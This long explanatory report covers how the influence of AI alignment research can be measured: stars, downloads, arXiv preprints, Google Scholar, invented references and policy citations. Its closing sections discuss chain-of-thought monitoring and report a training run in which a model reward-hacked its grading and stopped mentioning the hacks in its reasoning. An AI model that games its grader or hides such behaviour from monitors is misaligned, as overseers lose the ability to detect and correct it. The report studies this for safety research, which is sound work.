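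Even with a correlation of 0.374, the paper with more stars in a pair has only about a 63 per cent chance of also having more citations, using the same bell-curve approximation as for tweets. Adding up stars across repositories also credits papers for the popularity of other people's repositories. If a reading list with 20,000 stars links to 300 papers, each paper receives all 20,000. Guandalino and colleagues recommend their method for roughly ranking many papers, not for judging individual ones.

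The study measured success by citations, so it cannot show whether GitHub data can reveal influence that citations miss. If hundreds of engineers use a paper's code but hardly anyone cites the paper, the test would count it as a mistake for the model to rank the paper highly because of its stars. The data also excludes forum posts because the researchers extracted only links to arXiv, so a README that credits nostalgebraist's logit lens post would not be counted as evidence of the post's influence.

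### Bought stars

Anyone can buy GitHub stars. Merchants usually sell them in batches of 50 or 100 through their own websites, messaging apps or online marketplaces. Some users also agree to star one another's projects. Startups have bought stars to impress investors, and software developers have bought them to look better to employers.

To find suspicious stars, He and colleagues built a program called StarScout and ran it on GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024, which contain 326 million stars. StarScout looks for two patterns:

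- An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
- At least 50 accounts repeatedly star the same group of at least ten repositories, and each repository gets stars from at least 25 of these accounts within 30 days.

Someone who sells stars will find it hard to avoid both patterns, because the stars must come either from throwaway accounts or from accounts that fill many orders on a deadline.

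StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, just under 2 per cent of the total. Some fake accounts star famous projects to look normal, so a repository with fake stars has not necessarily bought any. To identify likely buyers, the researchers looked for repositories that gained more than 50 suspected fake stars in one month, with those stars making up more than half of that month's total. The suspected fakes also had to exceed 10 per cent of all the stars the repository had ever received. This left 18,617 repositories.

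Nobody outside GitHub can check directly whether a star is fake, so He and colleagues tested their detection method, StarScout, indirectly. It detected 81 per cent of the repositories in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, about 90 per cent of the 18,617 repositories suspected of buying stars had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. This is good evidence that most of the suspected repositories were fraudulent, but weaker evidence about those that remained online.

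Most of the deleted repositories seem to have spread malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Of the remaining repositories that the researchers classified by hand, about one in six was an AI or language model project, the largest group after spam and phishing. Many of these held the code for academic papers or startup products, so a high star count on an AI paper's repository may be inflated.

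Buying stars did not seem to bring lasting popularity. A 1 per cent increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with a 0.07 per cent increase in its real stars the next month, while a 1 per cent increase in real stars was associated with a further 0.36 per cent increase. After two months, having more fake stars was associated with gaining slightly fewer real ones. These are correlations, and people who buy stars may also be worse at maintaining software.

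A community of developers is harder to fake than a star count. Hao He and colleagues found 738 packages linked to repositories suspected of having fake stars, and about 70 per cent of those packages had no dependents. Many legitimate packages have no dependents either, but a project with thousands of stars and no dependents, issues or outside contributors deserves a closer look.

### What counts as a download?

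Download counts rarely show how many people use a package, though a download seems closer to use than a star does. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that PyPI does not display these counts because they are "highly inaccurate" and not particularly useful. They are inaccurate partly because pip keeps copies of packages it has already fetched, so reinstalling one may not add to the count. Many organisations also run mirrors, their own copies of the index. A mirror can lower the count by serving hundreds of users from one download, or raise it by copying packages nobody requested. Anyone can also raise the count with a script that downloads a package repeatedly.

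A model on Hugging Face can consist of dozens of files, so, according to the site's *Models Download Stats*, it counts requests for particular files, by default a few small ones such as config.json, which holds a model's settings. Every request for such a file counts as a download, including a HEAD request, which asks for information about a file without fetching it. A program that checks for a new version could therefore add a download each time it starts. But a model without a recognised file can show no downloads even if people regularly fetch it, as a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* explains.

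Hugging Face counts all dataset files fetched from one internet address within five minutes as one download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Someone who fetches a large dataset in stages over an hour may therefore register as several downloads. Before September 2024, Hugging Face counted only calls to its own loading function and missed manual downloads, so a jump in a dataset's downloads around that date may reflect the new rule.

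The most-liked models on Hugging Face, where likes work much like stars, are rarely the most downloaded. TheCUBE Research's analysis of 2026 activity found only one model in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes. About 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts text into lists of numbers for search and similar tasks. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but only 5,156 likes. People tend to like a new model when it is in the news, while older models used in working software can be downloaded for years.

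Better-documented models also tend to be more popular. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 66,909 Hugging Face models and found that documentation length and the number of code examples were among the best predictors of both downloads and likes. Clear instructions may attract users, or the owners of popular models may put more effort into their instructions. In either case, a researcher who describes a useful model poorly may be at a disadvantage.

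Download counts can also understate use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, points out that a company may download a model once, store it on its own servers and use it heavily without contacting Hugging Face again. The report nevertheless finds that downloads correlate strongly with the other usage data available. Download counts may therefore indicate fairly well which large model families are popular, even if the count for a particular model is unreliable.

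### Automated builds and AI agents

Automated systems make many software downloads. When a programmer changes a project, a continuous integration (CI) service often creates a clean virtual computer, installs everything the project needs and runs its tests. One busy project can download the same package hundreds of times a week this way.

Loïc Estève, who works on the machine learning library scikit-learn, examined the library's usage figures in *PyPI in the face*. It had about 100 million downloads a month, but its website had 1.2 million visitors. The most downloaded scikit-learn release in 2025 came out at Christmas 2021. More than half of all downloads in a one-day sample came from Amazon Linux, an operating system common on Amazon's cloud servers. Estève suspected that automated jobs were rebuilding their software from scratch, but could not prove it.

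In May 2025, the Python package scikit-learn was downloaded 102 million times and joblib 87 million times. Scikit-learn requires joblib, so joblib should have had at least as many downloads. The gap may exist because pip, the Python package installer, sometimes downloads many versions of a package while looking for one that is compatible with the other packages. A package can also be downloaded often without many people choosing it. Six, which helps code run on both Python 2 and Python 3, was still among the 20 most downloaded packages in 2025 because another popular package depends on it.

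Automated downloads are difficult to filter out. Only 10 to 15 per cent of scikit-learn downloads were labelled as coming from continuous integration (CI) systems. According to PyPI Stats, a service that reports download figures, most CI systems use the same installation programs as people do, so their downloads look the same in the data.

AI agents are now another source of traffic. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can search for models, run experiments and upload datasets on a user's behalf. In 2026, Hugging Face began publishing data on the agents that use its Python library, and reported tens of millions of requests from them. In June, Claude Code made 23.9 per cent of these requests and Codex 19.8 per cent, while agents without a registered name made 37.7 per cent. Cursor's command-line agent made 10.2 per cent of the requests but had 6.3 per cent of the users, so its users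 made more requests than average.

These figures show that agents use the site heavily, but not how much they inflate download counts. Hugging Face publishes only each agent's share of agent traffic, and the requests it counts include searches and uploads as well as downloads. The data also omit agents that access the site without using the Python library.

An agent's download can reflect real research, because a researcher may have asked the agent to run an experiment. But if the agent repeats the experiment on fifty fresh virtual machines, one project can produce fifty downloads. Agents therefore make it even harder to estimate the number of users from downloads, and a growing count may mean only that the same people are running more experiments.

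### Alignment tools

Downloads can far outnumber stars and forks, as they do for Inspect, a framework for testing language models from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). pepy.tech's *inspect-ai*, a page from mid-2026 or later, lists 115.5 million total downloads and 3.7 million in the previous 30 days, including downloads by automated continuous integration (CI) systems. In June 2026, Inspect had 550 forks and 2,170 stars, or about one star for every 1,700 downloads in the 30-day count. In August 2025, ecosyste.ms recorded 286 forks and 1,281 stars.

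Automated systems probably account for most of Inspect's 3.7 million monthly downloads, because far fewer people than that can be testing language models each month. The way downloads are spread across versions fits this explanation. The most popular release had only 6.2 per cent of the quarter's downloads, and releases outside the top eight had 79.4 per cent. A person who installs Inspect without choosing a version normally gets the latest, while an automated system often keeps requesting an old one. Frequent new releases would also spread out the downloads, so this pattern doesn't prove that most of them are automated.

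TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing the activity inside a language model, had 19,775 downloads a week in April 2026, according to DepScope's *transformer_lens*. Inspect's monthly figure is more than 40 times as high. But an AI company may run the same safety tests automatically on every new version of a model, downloading Inspect each time, while an interpretability researcher can install TransformerLens once and use it for months. The two services may also count downloads differently. The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how many researchers use each tool, and it is even less reliable as a measure of how much they have learned from it.

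The projects that build on a tool are much more informative. UK AISI's published list of extensions includes Petri, Anthropic's framework for testing hypotheses about alignment; OpenBench, a collection of tests from the chip company Groq; and Evaljobs, a Hugging Face tool for running evaluations on its hardware. These are documented cases of uptake by named organisations outside the British government. A tool from Meta uses TransformerLens to collect data from inside a model, according to SourcePulse's *llm-transparency-tool by facebookresearch*. SourcePulse's *SAELens by decoderesearch* reports that SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders, also works closely with TransformerLens.

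Counting the repositories that depend on a library gives a smaller total than counting its downloads. USC Viterbi's *Open Source / Software*, a researcher's record of the impact of his group's software, is an example from outside alignment. It reports more than 59 million downloads for PyOD, a library for detecting unusual data, and about 5,567 public repositories that depend on it, or more than 10,000 downloads per repository. The repository count is probably more useful, because a reader can open those repositories and see what PyOD does in them.

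Even a list of dependents measures use of the software rather than the influence of the idea behind it. The tuned lens repository had 512 stars and 57 forks in August 2025, according to ecosyste.ms. None of those stars or forks count toward nostalgebraist's original post on the logit lens, the method the tuned lens builds on.

### Research without code

Janus's "Simulators" offers a way to think about language models but includes no software, so it has no repository or star count. Shanahan and his colleagues used its ideas in an article, and fork and download counts don't record that use. If an evaluator enters these missing values as zeros, the post looks less influential than any repository with a few stars.

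Code repositories and downloads are also poor measures of influence for much of the work on alignment foundations, which consists of definitions, arguments and proofs. A theoretical paper on arXiv can still appear in someone's README, but Guandalino and colleagues found that GitHub mentions a much smaller share of mathematics papers than of computer science papers. These measures also work poorly for policy proposals, since an official who adopts one has no reason to download anything.

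A funder who compared research groups by stars or downloads would favour those that build tools, whatever the quality of their research. Theorists could respond by releasing small demonstration packages, which would raise their counts but might not help anyone understand the theory.

Some useful research reduces download counts. If a paper convinces engineers that a popular safety test does not work, they stop downloading the test, and the paper's influence appears only as a decline in the test's downloads.

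## Do preprints and Google Scholar close the gap?

Alignment researchers can get a citation count for a forum post by rewriting it as an arXiv preprint, because free indexes such as OpenAlex and Google Scholar collect papers from arXiv. In an Alignment Forum post, one researcher urged colleagues to do this. The researcher argued that a paper on arXiv is easier to find in academic searches and reaches people who never visit the forum, some of whom will build on it or criticise it usefully. Citations also attract more citations, since people are more likely to read a paper that others have already cited. The researcher thought that most forum posts did not belong on arXiv, but that many research posts would fit in there.

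### What it costs to move a post

If a post already looks like a paper, submitting it to arXiv can take less than an hour. One commenter with 28 papers there usually needed less than 15 minutes. Most forum posts do not look like papers, though, and people who had converted theirs described much more work.

| Work | Writing the original | Turning it into a paper | Outcome when the authors commented |
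|---|---|---|---|
| Types of Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it) | well under 300 hours | about 100 hours, shared | on arXiv; 7 citations in the first year, 50 more since |
| Why people work on agent foundations | perhaps under 20 hours | 109 to 149 hours | on arXiv; no citations yet |
| Summary of a project to model AI risk | 1,000 to 3,000 hours for the whole project | a few dozen hours of paid editing | on arXiv; no citations yet |
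| Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking | not stated | about $200 for conversion to LaTeX | rejected twice |
| Introductory series on brain-like AI | not stated | hired help | rejected; posted on another server, OSF |

The agent foundations paper has the best records of conversion time. Its author logged 89 hours, and a co-author estimated another 20 to 60 and rounded the total to about 150. The conversion took at least five times as long as writing the original post. The co-author thought much of this time improved the work, because it went into new text, figures and references. He saw no value in the hours spent adopting a scholarly style or adjusting margins, and only those hours should count as time spent on getting the paper indexed.

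Nanda's post was about grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. arXiv's moderators rejected a plain PDF of it as a "blog post", which they do not accept, and then rejected a properly typeset version too, although one moderator had apparently liked the research. A fuller paper on the work appeared on arXiv in January 2023. Another commenter advised authors not to submit anything that had taken less than 300 hours, but arXiv accepted the agent foundations paper, which had taken far less.

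The 57 citations to the Goodhart paper are encouraging, but two other works that the same person put on arXiv had none. Some of the 57 citing papers might have cited the original post if there had been no preprint, in which case the preprint only made their citations countable.

### How Google Scholar lists forum posts

Google Scholar sometimes lists posts that nobody has converted. Its crawler may classify a page as scholarly and extract the title, author and date. Google Scholar can also create an entry from a bibliography when an indexed paper cites a work it cannot find, without checking that the work exists. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted references to nonexistent papers, and Google Scholar listed those papers.

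Google Scholar's listing of posts is patchy because a post's inclusion depends on whether an academic happened to cite it or the crawler accepted it. When one EA Forum user searched Google Scholar for the forum's address, about 48 links came up, some with the wrong titles. Those titles were probably wrong because the forum's pages lacked machine-readable labels, so the software had to infer them.

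A site's developers can add these labels. The writer Gwern got his personal website into Google Scholar by copying a few lines of code from another researcher's site. An EA Forum developer prepared to do the same but worried that Google would treat a mostly non-academic forum as spam. A search specialist was more than 90 per cent confident that Google would ignore the posts it did not want, though he had no source for this. Google's published guidelines give some support to the developer's worry, because they ask for sites made up mainly of scholarly articles.

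Google Scholar can show the wrong citation count even for a forum post it lists. Suppose 30 papers cite a post, 50 cite its arXiv version, and 10 of these cite both. If Google Scholar keeps two records, someone who finds only the preprint sees 50 citations, whereas a merged record would show 70. If the software merges two different works, the citations of both are counted for one of them. Gwern regularly looks for split records of his own work and merges them by hand, but an author without a Google Scholar profile cannot merge records.

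A split can also raise an author's h-index, which is the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each. An author with nine papers cited at least 11 times each and a tenth cited 30 times has an h-index of 10. If the software splits the tenth paper into two records with 15 citations each, the h-index rises to 11 without any new citations.

### Citation tools, DOIs and archives

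Forum users have proposed a button, like the one on the mathematics site MathOverflow, that gives a ready-made reference for any post. It would be easy to build and help authors cite posts consistently. But the button alone would not give the post a record in a citation database, so the database would still drop the reference. LessWrong's developers built most of a tool that exports posts as academic-looking PDFs before they shelved it.

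Giving each post a DOI would supply the missing record, because OpenAlex collects records from DOI registration agencies. *Requirements for a cooperative information infrastructure* (Ochsner and Pampel, 2026) describes Rogue Scholar, an archive of scholarly blogs that launched in 2023 and held 171 blogs by October 2025. It collects each new post through the blog's feed, stores the text, and registers a DOI with the title and authors. It also records the works listed under a "References" heading as the post's citations. If a forum used such a service, citations between its posts and papers could count in both directions.

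Ochsner and Pampel studied 866 German scholarly blogs and interviewed 13 bloggers, then drew up 13 requirements for a shared system of archives. Two matter particularly for alignment forums. An archive should keep comments, which on the forums often contain the main criticism of a post, and it should mark substantial revisions as new versions. For example, nostalgebraist revised the logit lens post, so a reader may need to know which version a paper cited.

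Few blogs in the study had DOIs, apart from those on Hypotheses, a humanities and social sciences platform that assigns them automatically. More than half the sample came from the catalogue of that platform's operator, so DOIs are probably rarer among German blogs as a whole. Archives can also fail, as happened with BlogForever, an earlier EU-funded archive whose repository is no longer available.

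### Do journals cite work that no journal has published?

A record in a citation database does little for a preprint if authors refuse to cite unreviewed work. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, collected about 3.1 million preprints from six servers, including arXiv and the biology server bioRxiv, and matched 98 per cent of them to OpenAlex. They examined citations from long-established journals, concentrating on biology. They call a preprint "without curation" if it still had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal two or more years after posting.

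The number of preprints has grown quickly, so citations to them would have increased even if authors' habits had stayed the same. To allow for this, Miura and Sakata calculated

ratio = (preprints' share of the journals' references) / (preprints' share of all citable works)

A ratio of 1 would mean that authors had no preference between preprints and journal articles. If preprints made up 10 per cent of the literature and 1 per cent of the references, the ratio would be 0.1. The actual ratios were about 0.1 or lower, meaning that authors cited preprints 10 to 20 times less often than they would have with no preference.

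The ratio nevertheless rose steeply after 2014, both for preprints that journals later published and for those they did not. In 2021, nearly 19 per cent of the journal articles cited at least one preprint without curation. By 2022 the ratio had fallen to about half that, which Miura and Sakata attribute to a loss of trust after COVID-19 results in preprints conflicted with those in journals.

Miura and Sakata also think trust matters more than ease of searching. The ratio jumped after Crossref, one of the DOI agencies, created a separate category for preprints in late 2016, but it did not rise when arXiv gave many more of its papers DOIs in 2021 and 2022. The arXiv comparison is weak because the ratio was falling for other reasons in those years. The biology results also may not apply to machine learning, where a paper accepted by a conference such as NeurIPS might never appear in a journal.

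The study shows that a work can be cited without appearing in a journal. Grigori Perelman published three mathematics papers only on arXiv in 2002 and 2003, and they had more than 6,000 citations by 2025. But Miura and Sakata had to leave out preprint servers for philosophy, linguistics and cryptography because these do not issue DOIs, so the large databases generally do not index their papers.

### What a citation count adds together

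Authors cite a work to credit a method, support a claim, satisfy a reviewer or show that they know the literature. Some copy references from earlier papers. Others cite a work to refute it. If a paper presents a test for deception in language models and forty later papers show that the test fails, the paper has certainly influenced research, but its forty citations are not evidence of good quality.

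The size of a subfield also affects citation counts. Suppose 5,000 papers a year are about testing language models, and 2 per cent of them cite a particular benchmark (a standard set of test questions). The benchmark gains 100 citations a year. If only 60 papers a year are about the theory of rational agents, a theorem that half of them cite gains 30.

Evaluators often correct for this by dividing a work's citations by the average for its field and year. If the average is 80 for papers on testing and 10 for papers on agent theory, the benchmark scores 1.25 and the theorem scores 3. But the score depends on which field the evaluator chooses. If the theorem is compared with machine learning as a whole, where the average might be 40, its score falls to 0.75. Dividing by an average also doesn't make the two counts comparable, because they record different things. Most people who cite a benchmark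 have run it, while a theorem may change which problems its readers think are worth studying.

Fame also brings citations. Ibrahim and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which reviewers were kinder to papers by well-known authors, and those papers gathered citations faster. Work from a famous AI laboratory probably has the same advantage, and it also has a larger audience from the start. Its high citation counts therefore partly reflect where it came from.

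### Made-up papers and bought citations

Google Scholar finds forum posts and reports because it indexes almost anything, but this also makes the index easy to manipulate. In *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) raised researchers' citation counts by uploading false papers.

Ibrahim and colleagues invented an author at an invented university, had ChatGPT write 20 articles about fake news that cited one another, and uploaded them to three preprint servers. They could not open an arXiv account, because arXiv required an email address from a research institution or an endorsement from another scientist. Google Scholar soon credited the invented author with 380 citations and listed him as the 36th most cited researcher on fake news. One server deleted the articles after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations.

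They then bought 50 citations from a company that advertised a citation-boosting service. The citations came from five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry. In two of the five, the main text mentioned none of the works in the bibliography.

To help others spot bought citations, the researchers proposed the c²-index, which measures how concentrated an author's citations are. It is the largest number n such that n papers each cite the author at least n times. Most researchers have a very low c²-index, because few papers cite the same person repeatedly. The five most suspicious authors in the study scored between 23 and 45. A pioneer can have a high index too, so the team also looked at the share of an author's citations that came from these papers. For highly successful scientists, that share rarely exceeded 10 per cent.

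Stricter databases are harder to game in this way, but they also miss legitimate citations. In the year each suspicious author's citations peaked, Scopus recorded on average 96 per cent fewer citations than Google Scholar. For comparable authors with normal records, it recorded 43 per cent fewer. An alignment researcher cited mostly in preprints would also have far fewer citations in Scopus, so a large gap between the two databases is not evidence of fraud.

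### Invented references and mass-produced papers

Language models sometimes invent references, and some authors do not check them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Their software looked up each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, set aside entries that did not look like academic works, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some genuine references always fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure sources. The team therefore counted only the increase since language models came into wide use:

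invented share ≈ share of unmatched references now − share before

By August 2025, about one in 250 references on arXiv (0.39 per cent) was invented. The researchers estimated that the four collections they studied would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The method assumes that nothing else changed. If authors now cite more blog posts and company web pages, and the filter misses some of them, part of the increase comes from real references to work that databases do not cover.

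Checks elsewhere support the main finding. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 17 invented references in the 2026 proceedings of a computing education conference, up from 3 the year before. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes a scan by the company GPTZero that found more than 100 invented references in published NeurIPS papers.

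Moderators and reviewers miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 per cent of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. Among bioRxiv preprints that later became journal articles, 85 per cent of the invented references remained after publication.

An invented reference adds nothing to any real paper's citation count, so its direct effect is small. The real references in papers that contain invented ones may matter more. Zhao and colleagues found signs that these real references favoured already productive and highly cited authors more than the references in similar papers did. This suggests that language models recommend well-known researchers' work and that authors accept the recommendations.

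Newer research tools search an index of real papers before they answer. The librarian Aaron Tay tested 100 references from such tools and found that the tools almost never invent references, though they sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it does not support. But a tool that searches only a scholarly index cannot recommend a forum post that is missing from the index. If researchers find more of their reading this way, such posts could be cited less often.

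AI also makes papers quicker to write. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which names AI tools as one cause. Each extra paper cites other work, so there are far more citations overall, and fifty citations gained in 2026 are probably a smaller achievement than fifty gained in 2022.

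### arXiv's current rules

arXiv has tightened its rules in response, and an author who wants to move a forum post there now has to meet several conditions:

- First-time submitters need an endorsement from an established author, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports.
- The computer science section considers review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review, according to *Attention Authors* (2025).
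- Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may make two new submissions a month and have three under consideration at once. Rejected submissions count towards the limit, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy.
- Authors who leave unmistakable signs of unchecked AI output in a paper, such as invented references, risk a year's suspension. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that some will then have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before they can post freely again.

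arXiv normally holds all the authors of a paper responsible for its content, so one careless co-author can get the others suspended. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts approve of the suspensions but doubt that arXiv can apply them at scale.

The rule on position papers is the most serious obstacle for alignment research. A record matters most for essays like Janus's "Simulators", which propose a way of thinking and contain no experiment, and moderators could easily class these as position papers. Forum users used to recommend arXiv's Computers and Society section for conceptual work, but that section is part of computer science, so the same rule applies.

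The monthly limit rules out another idea from the forum, that someone else could convert and submit good posts in bulk so their authors wouldn't have to. A single volunteer could now submit at most 24 a year. An astrophysicist points out on the blog telescoper (2026) that large teams can get round the limit by having different co-authors submit, but a researcher working alone cannot.

### What better indexing can recover

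Better indexing can recover references that databases dropped from papers. If the posts by nostalgebraist and Janus had DOIs and database records, OpenAlex could match them to the existing references in the tuned lens paper and the role-play article. A forum could register DOIs for all its research posts automatically, which would take each author far less time than a 150-hour rewrite and would not depend on arXiv's moderators.

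Researchers could also measure how many references are missing. Zhao and colleagues extracted 44 million references from arXiv papers to look for invented ones. Searching the same collection for LessWrong and Alignment Forum web addresses would give a minimum count of the genuine references that databases drop.

Indexing can only capture references that authors wrote. Papers that credit the simulator idea only to Shanahan and his colleagues would still not count as citations of Janus, and hidden citations would still be missed. A few more authors might cite the original post if it had a DOI. But a DOI wouldn't capture the influence of an idea that spread through a conversation or changed a decision inside a company. Evidence of that influence has to come from other documents or from the people involved.

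## Can influence on companies and governments be traced in documents?

When acting on research, governments publish strategies, guidance and codes of practice, and AI companies publish system cards and safety frameworks. System cards report how a company tested a new model and what safety measures it added. Safety frameworks set out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. A reference to alignment research in one of these documents shows that the research reached someone outside the research community, but not that it changed what they did.

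### How a policy index finds references

Overton, launched in 2019, is a searchable index of policy documents. It defines these as documents written mainly for or by policymakers and published by an organisation that works on policy. The index therefore includes documents from think tanks, charities and international bodies as well as governments.

*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Overton detects references. Its software searches the full text of a document for strings that look like references and extracts details such as the title, source and year. It then searches the DOI agency Crossref for a scholarly work with the same details. To find references to other policy documents, it compares the details with documents already in Overton.

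This method suits medicine and economics better than alignment. arXiv registers its DOIs with DataCite rather than Crossref, so a search of Crossref alone would miss a preprint that no journal has published. A forum post has no Crossref record either, and Overton could match it only if it indexed the forum as a policy source.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper on whether people can oversee AI models by reading their written reasoning. Tomek Korbak and five co-authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, although the paper gives its authors' own views and is not an official text. Of its 43 references, 27 link to arXiv and seven to conference or journal papers. The other nine are four reports on company websites, two pages from nonprofits, a joint report by the British and American governments' AI institutes, an essay on a personal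 website and an Alignment Forum post.

If a ministry published a policy document with the same reference list, Overton would probably miss most of the references. A reader can avoid this problem by sorting them by hand. That would be worth doing for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI risks, before anyone relies on an automated count of its references.

### What the Overton study found

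Murat and colleagues analysed all 17.5 million policy documents in Overton in June 2025. They kept a scholarly reference only if at least one of four citation databases held the cited work, which removed about 5 per cent of the cited DOIs. Only 7.7 per cent of the documents had a scholarly reference, and 10.6 per cent referred to another policy document. The proportion that cited research varied greatly with the type of publisher:

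| Publisher | Share of all documents | Share of its documents that cite research |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| International bodies | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Other, such as repositories and charities | 0.3% | 68.3% |

By these figures, think tanks produced about a quarter of the documents that cite research but only 6 per cent of all documents. Many "policy citations" may therefore mean that a work is popular with think tanks, some of which have little effect on what governments do.

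A few documents contain enormous numbers of references. One had 14,633, while more than nine in ten had none. To stop such documents from dominating the average, Murat and colleagues used a geometric mean:

average = exp(Σ ln(R + 1) / n) − 1

where R is the number of references in a document and n is the number of documents. If nine documents have no references and a tenth has 99, the ordinary mean is 9.9 and the geometric mean is about 0.6. For the whole of Overton, the ordinary mean was 1.36 scholarly references per document and the geometric mean was 0.17.

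The researchers warn that such counts favour English-language documents, which make up 67 per cent of the index but contain 83 per cent of its scholarly references, partly because the software works best on Western reference styles. Overton is also designed to miss a reference rather than record a false one. The share of documents that cite research has fallen over time, but this may be because Overton has added more government documents, which seldom cite any. The trend alone does not show that governments have lost interest in evidence.

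How often policy documents cite research also depends on their subject. Those about health and the economy often cite it, while those about law and politics more often cite other policy documents. Rules for AI companies are closer to the second group, so a paper could influence a regulation without being cited in it. Murat and colleagues point out that officials may consult research and leave it out of the final text.

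### How strong is a reference as evidence?

Suppose a government office that must approve AI models cites a paper describing a new test for deception. The reference could be anything from a courtesy to the reason for a decision. Four levels of evidence help to separate these cases:

| Level | What the office's document contains | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | The paper appears in a list of research on deception | Whether any official read it |
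| Cited for a claim | The office cites the paper as evidence that models sometimes deceive | Whether the claim affected any decision |
| Method used | The office reports results from running the test | Whether it would have run a similar test anyway |
| Decision changed | The office had planned to approve a model and refused because of the result | How much other reasons contributed |

A mention of a paper in a document shows attention, and use of its method shows uptake. A paper influences policy only when it changes a decision, and showing that requires some record of what the company or government would otherwise have done. None of these levels measures the paper's quality, since a flawed test can still lead a company or government to refuse a model.

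Company documents often reach the third level. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic included a detailed alignment assessment for the first time, covering "misalignment risks identified in our research". It also wrote that its tests had informed its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than Sonnet 4. This is good evidence that Anthropic used safety research when it released a model, but weaker evidence that the research changed the company's decision, because Anthropic does not say in the card what it would have done without the tests.

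Successive versions of a safety framework can help date a change. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists three versions, from May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. It names four main areas of risk and describes the approach to misalignment as exploratory. Eleven months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had a long section on loss of control, including an assessment of whether the model cheats or exceeds its instructions. Alignment research may have prompted Google to report much more on this subject, but so may more capable models, new regulation or other companies' example.

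### The advice on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak and colleagues explain why this helps people oversee the models. A language model passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers, and information can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the written text. People can usually understand that text because models learned from human language, so an automated monitor can look for remarks such as "Let's hack".

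Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful. If a model gets high scores by tampering with the tests for its code, its trainers might penalise any reasoning that mentions tampering. The model can then avoid the penalty by no longer tampering, or by tampering without mentioning it. Korbak and colleagues cite a March 2025 preprint by Bowen Baker and colleagues for the risk that pressure on the reasoning makes it a less faithful account of how the model decides.

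Their own recommendations were milder than a ban on such penalties. They asked developers to create tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They thought a company might reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning if supervising that reasoning made the model behave much better. They also warned that a firm commitment to leave the reasoning alone could rule out useful safety methods.

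Scott Emmons and Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the position paper, soon took up its call for tests with two colleagues. Their paper, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), cites the position paper for the warning that readable reasoning may not last. It also provides a prompt that lets any capable language model grade how readable and complete another model's reasoning is. The position paper had suggested using a language model to judge readability, so the later paper probably uses that proposal as well as citing the warning. Because the two papers share authors, this is not independent uptake.

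In October 2026, Dragan and Popa explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. To illustrate why, they described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the details from Google's longer report in a LessWrong thread, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not produce a model for release. Signs of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading, rose by 26 per cent in the model's solutions, while words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

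If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A monitor that relied on the model's own words would have missed about four times as many hacks at the end as at the start. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause, although this comparison comes from only two small runs.

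### Did the papers cause Google's practice?

Google's policy matches the concern in the 2025 papers, and its researchers knew about that concern. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the Google post, and ten of her colleagues at Google DeepMind were among the position paper's 41 authors. Because of this overlap, the paper may have recorded what Google's researchers already believed.

The paper itself gives another reason to doubt that it introduced the practice. Korbak and colleagues wrote that developers mostly did not directly supervise the written reasoning of reasoning models, and they worried that monitoring depended on "the way frontier models are trained today". The paper partly defended an existing practice, so if it succeeded, companies carried on as before, and this kind of influence leaves almost no trace in documents.

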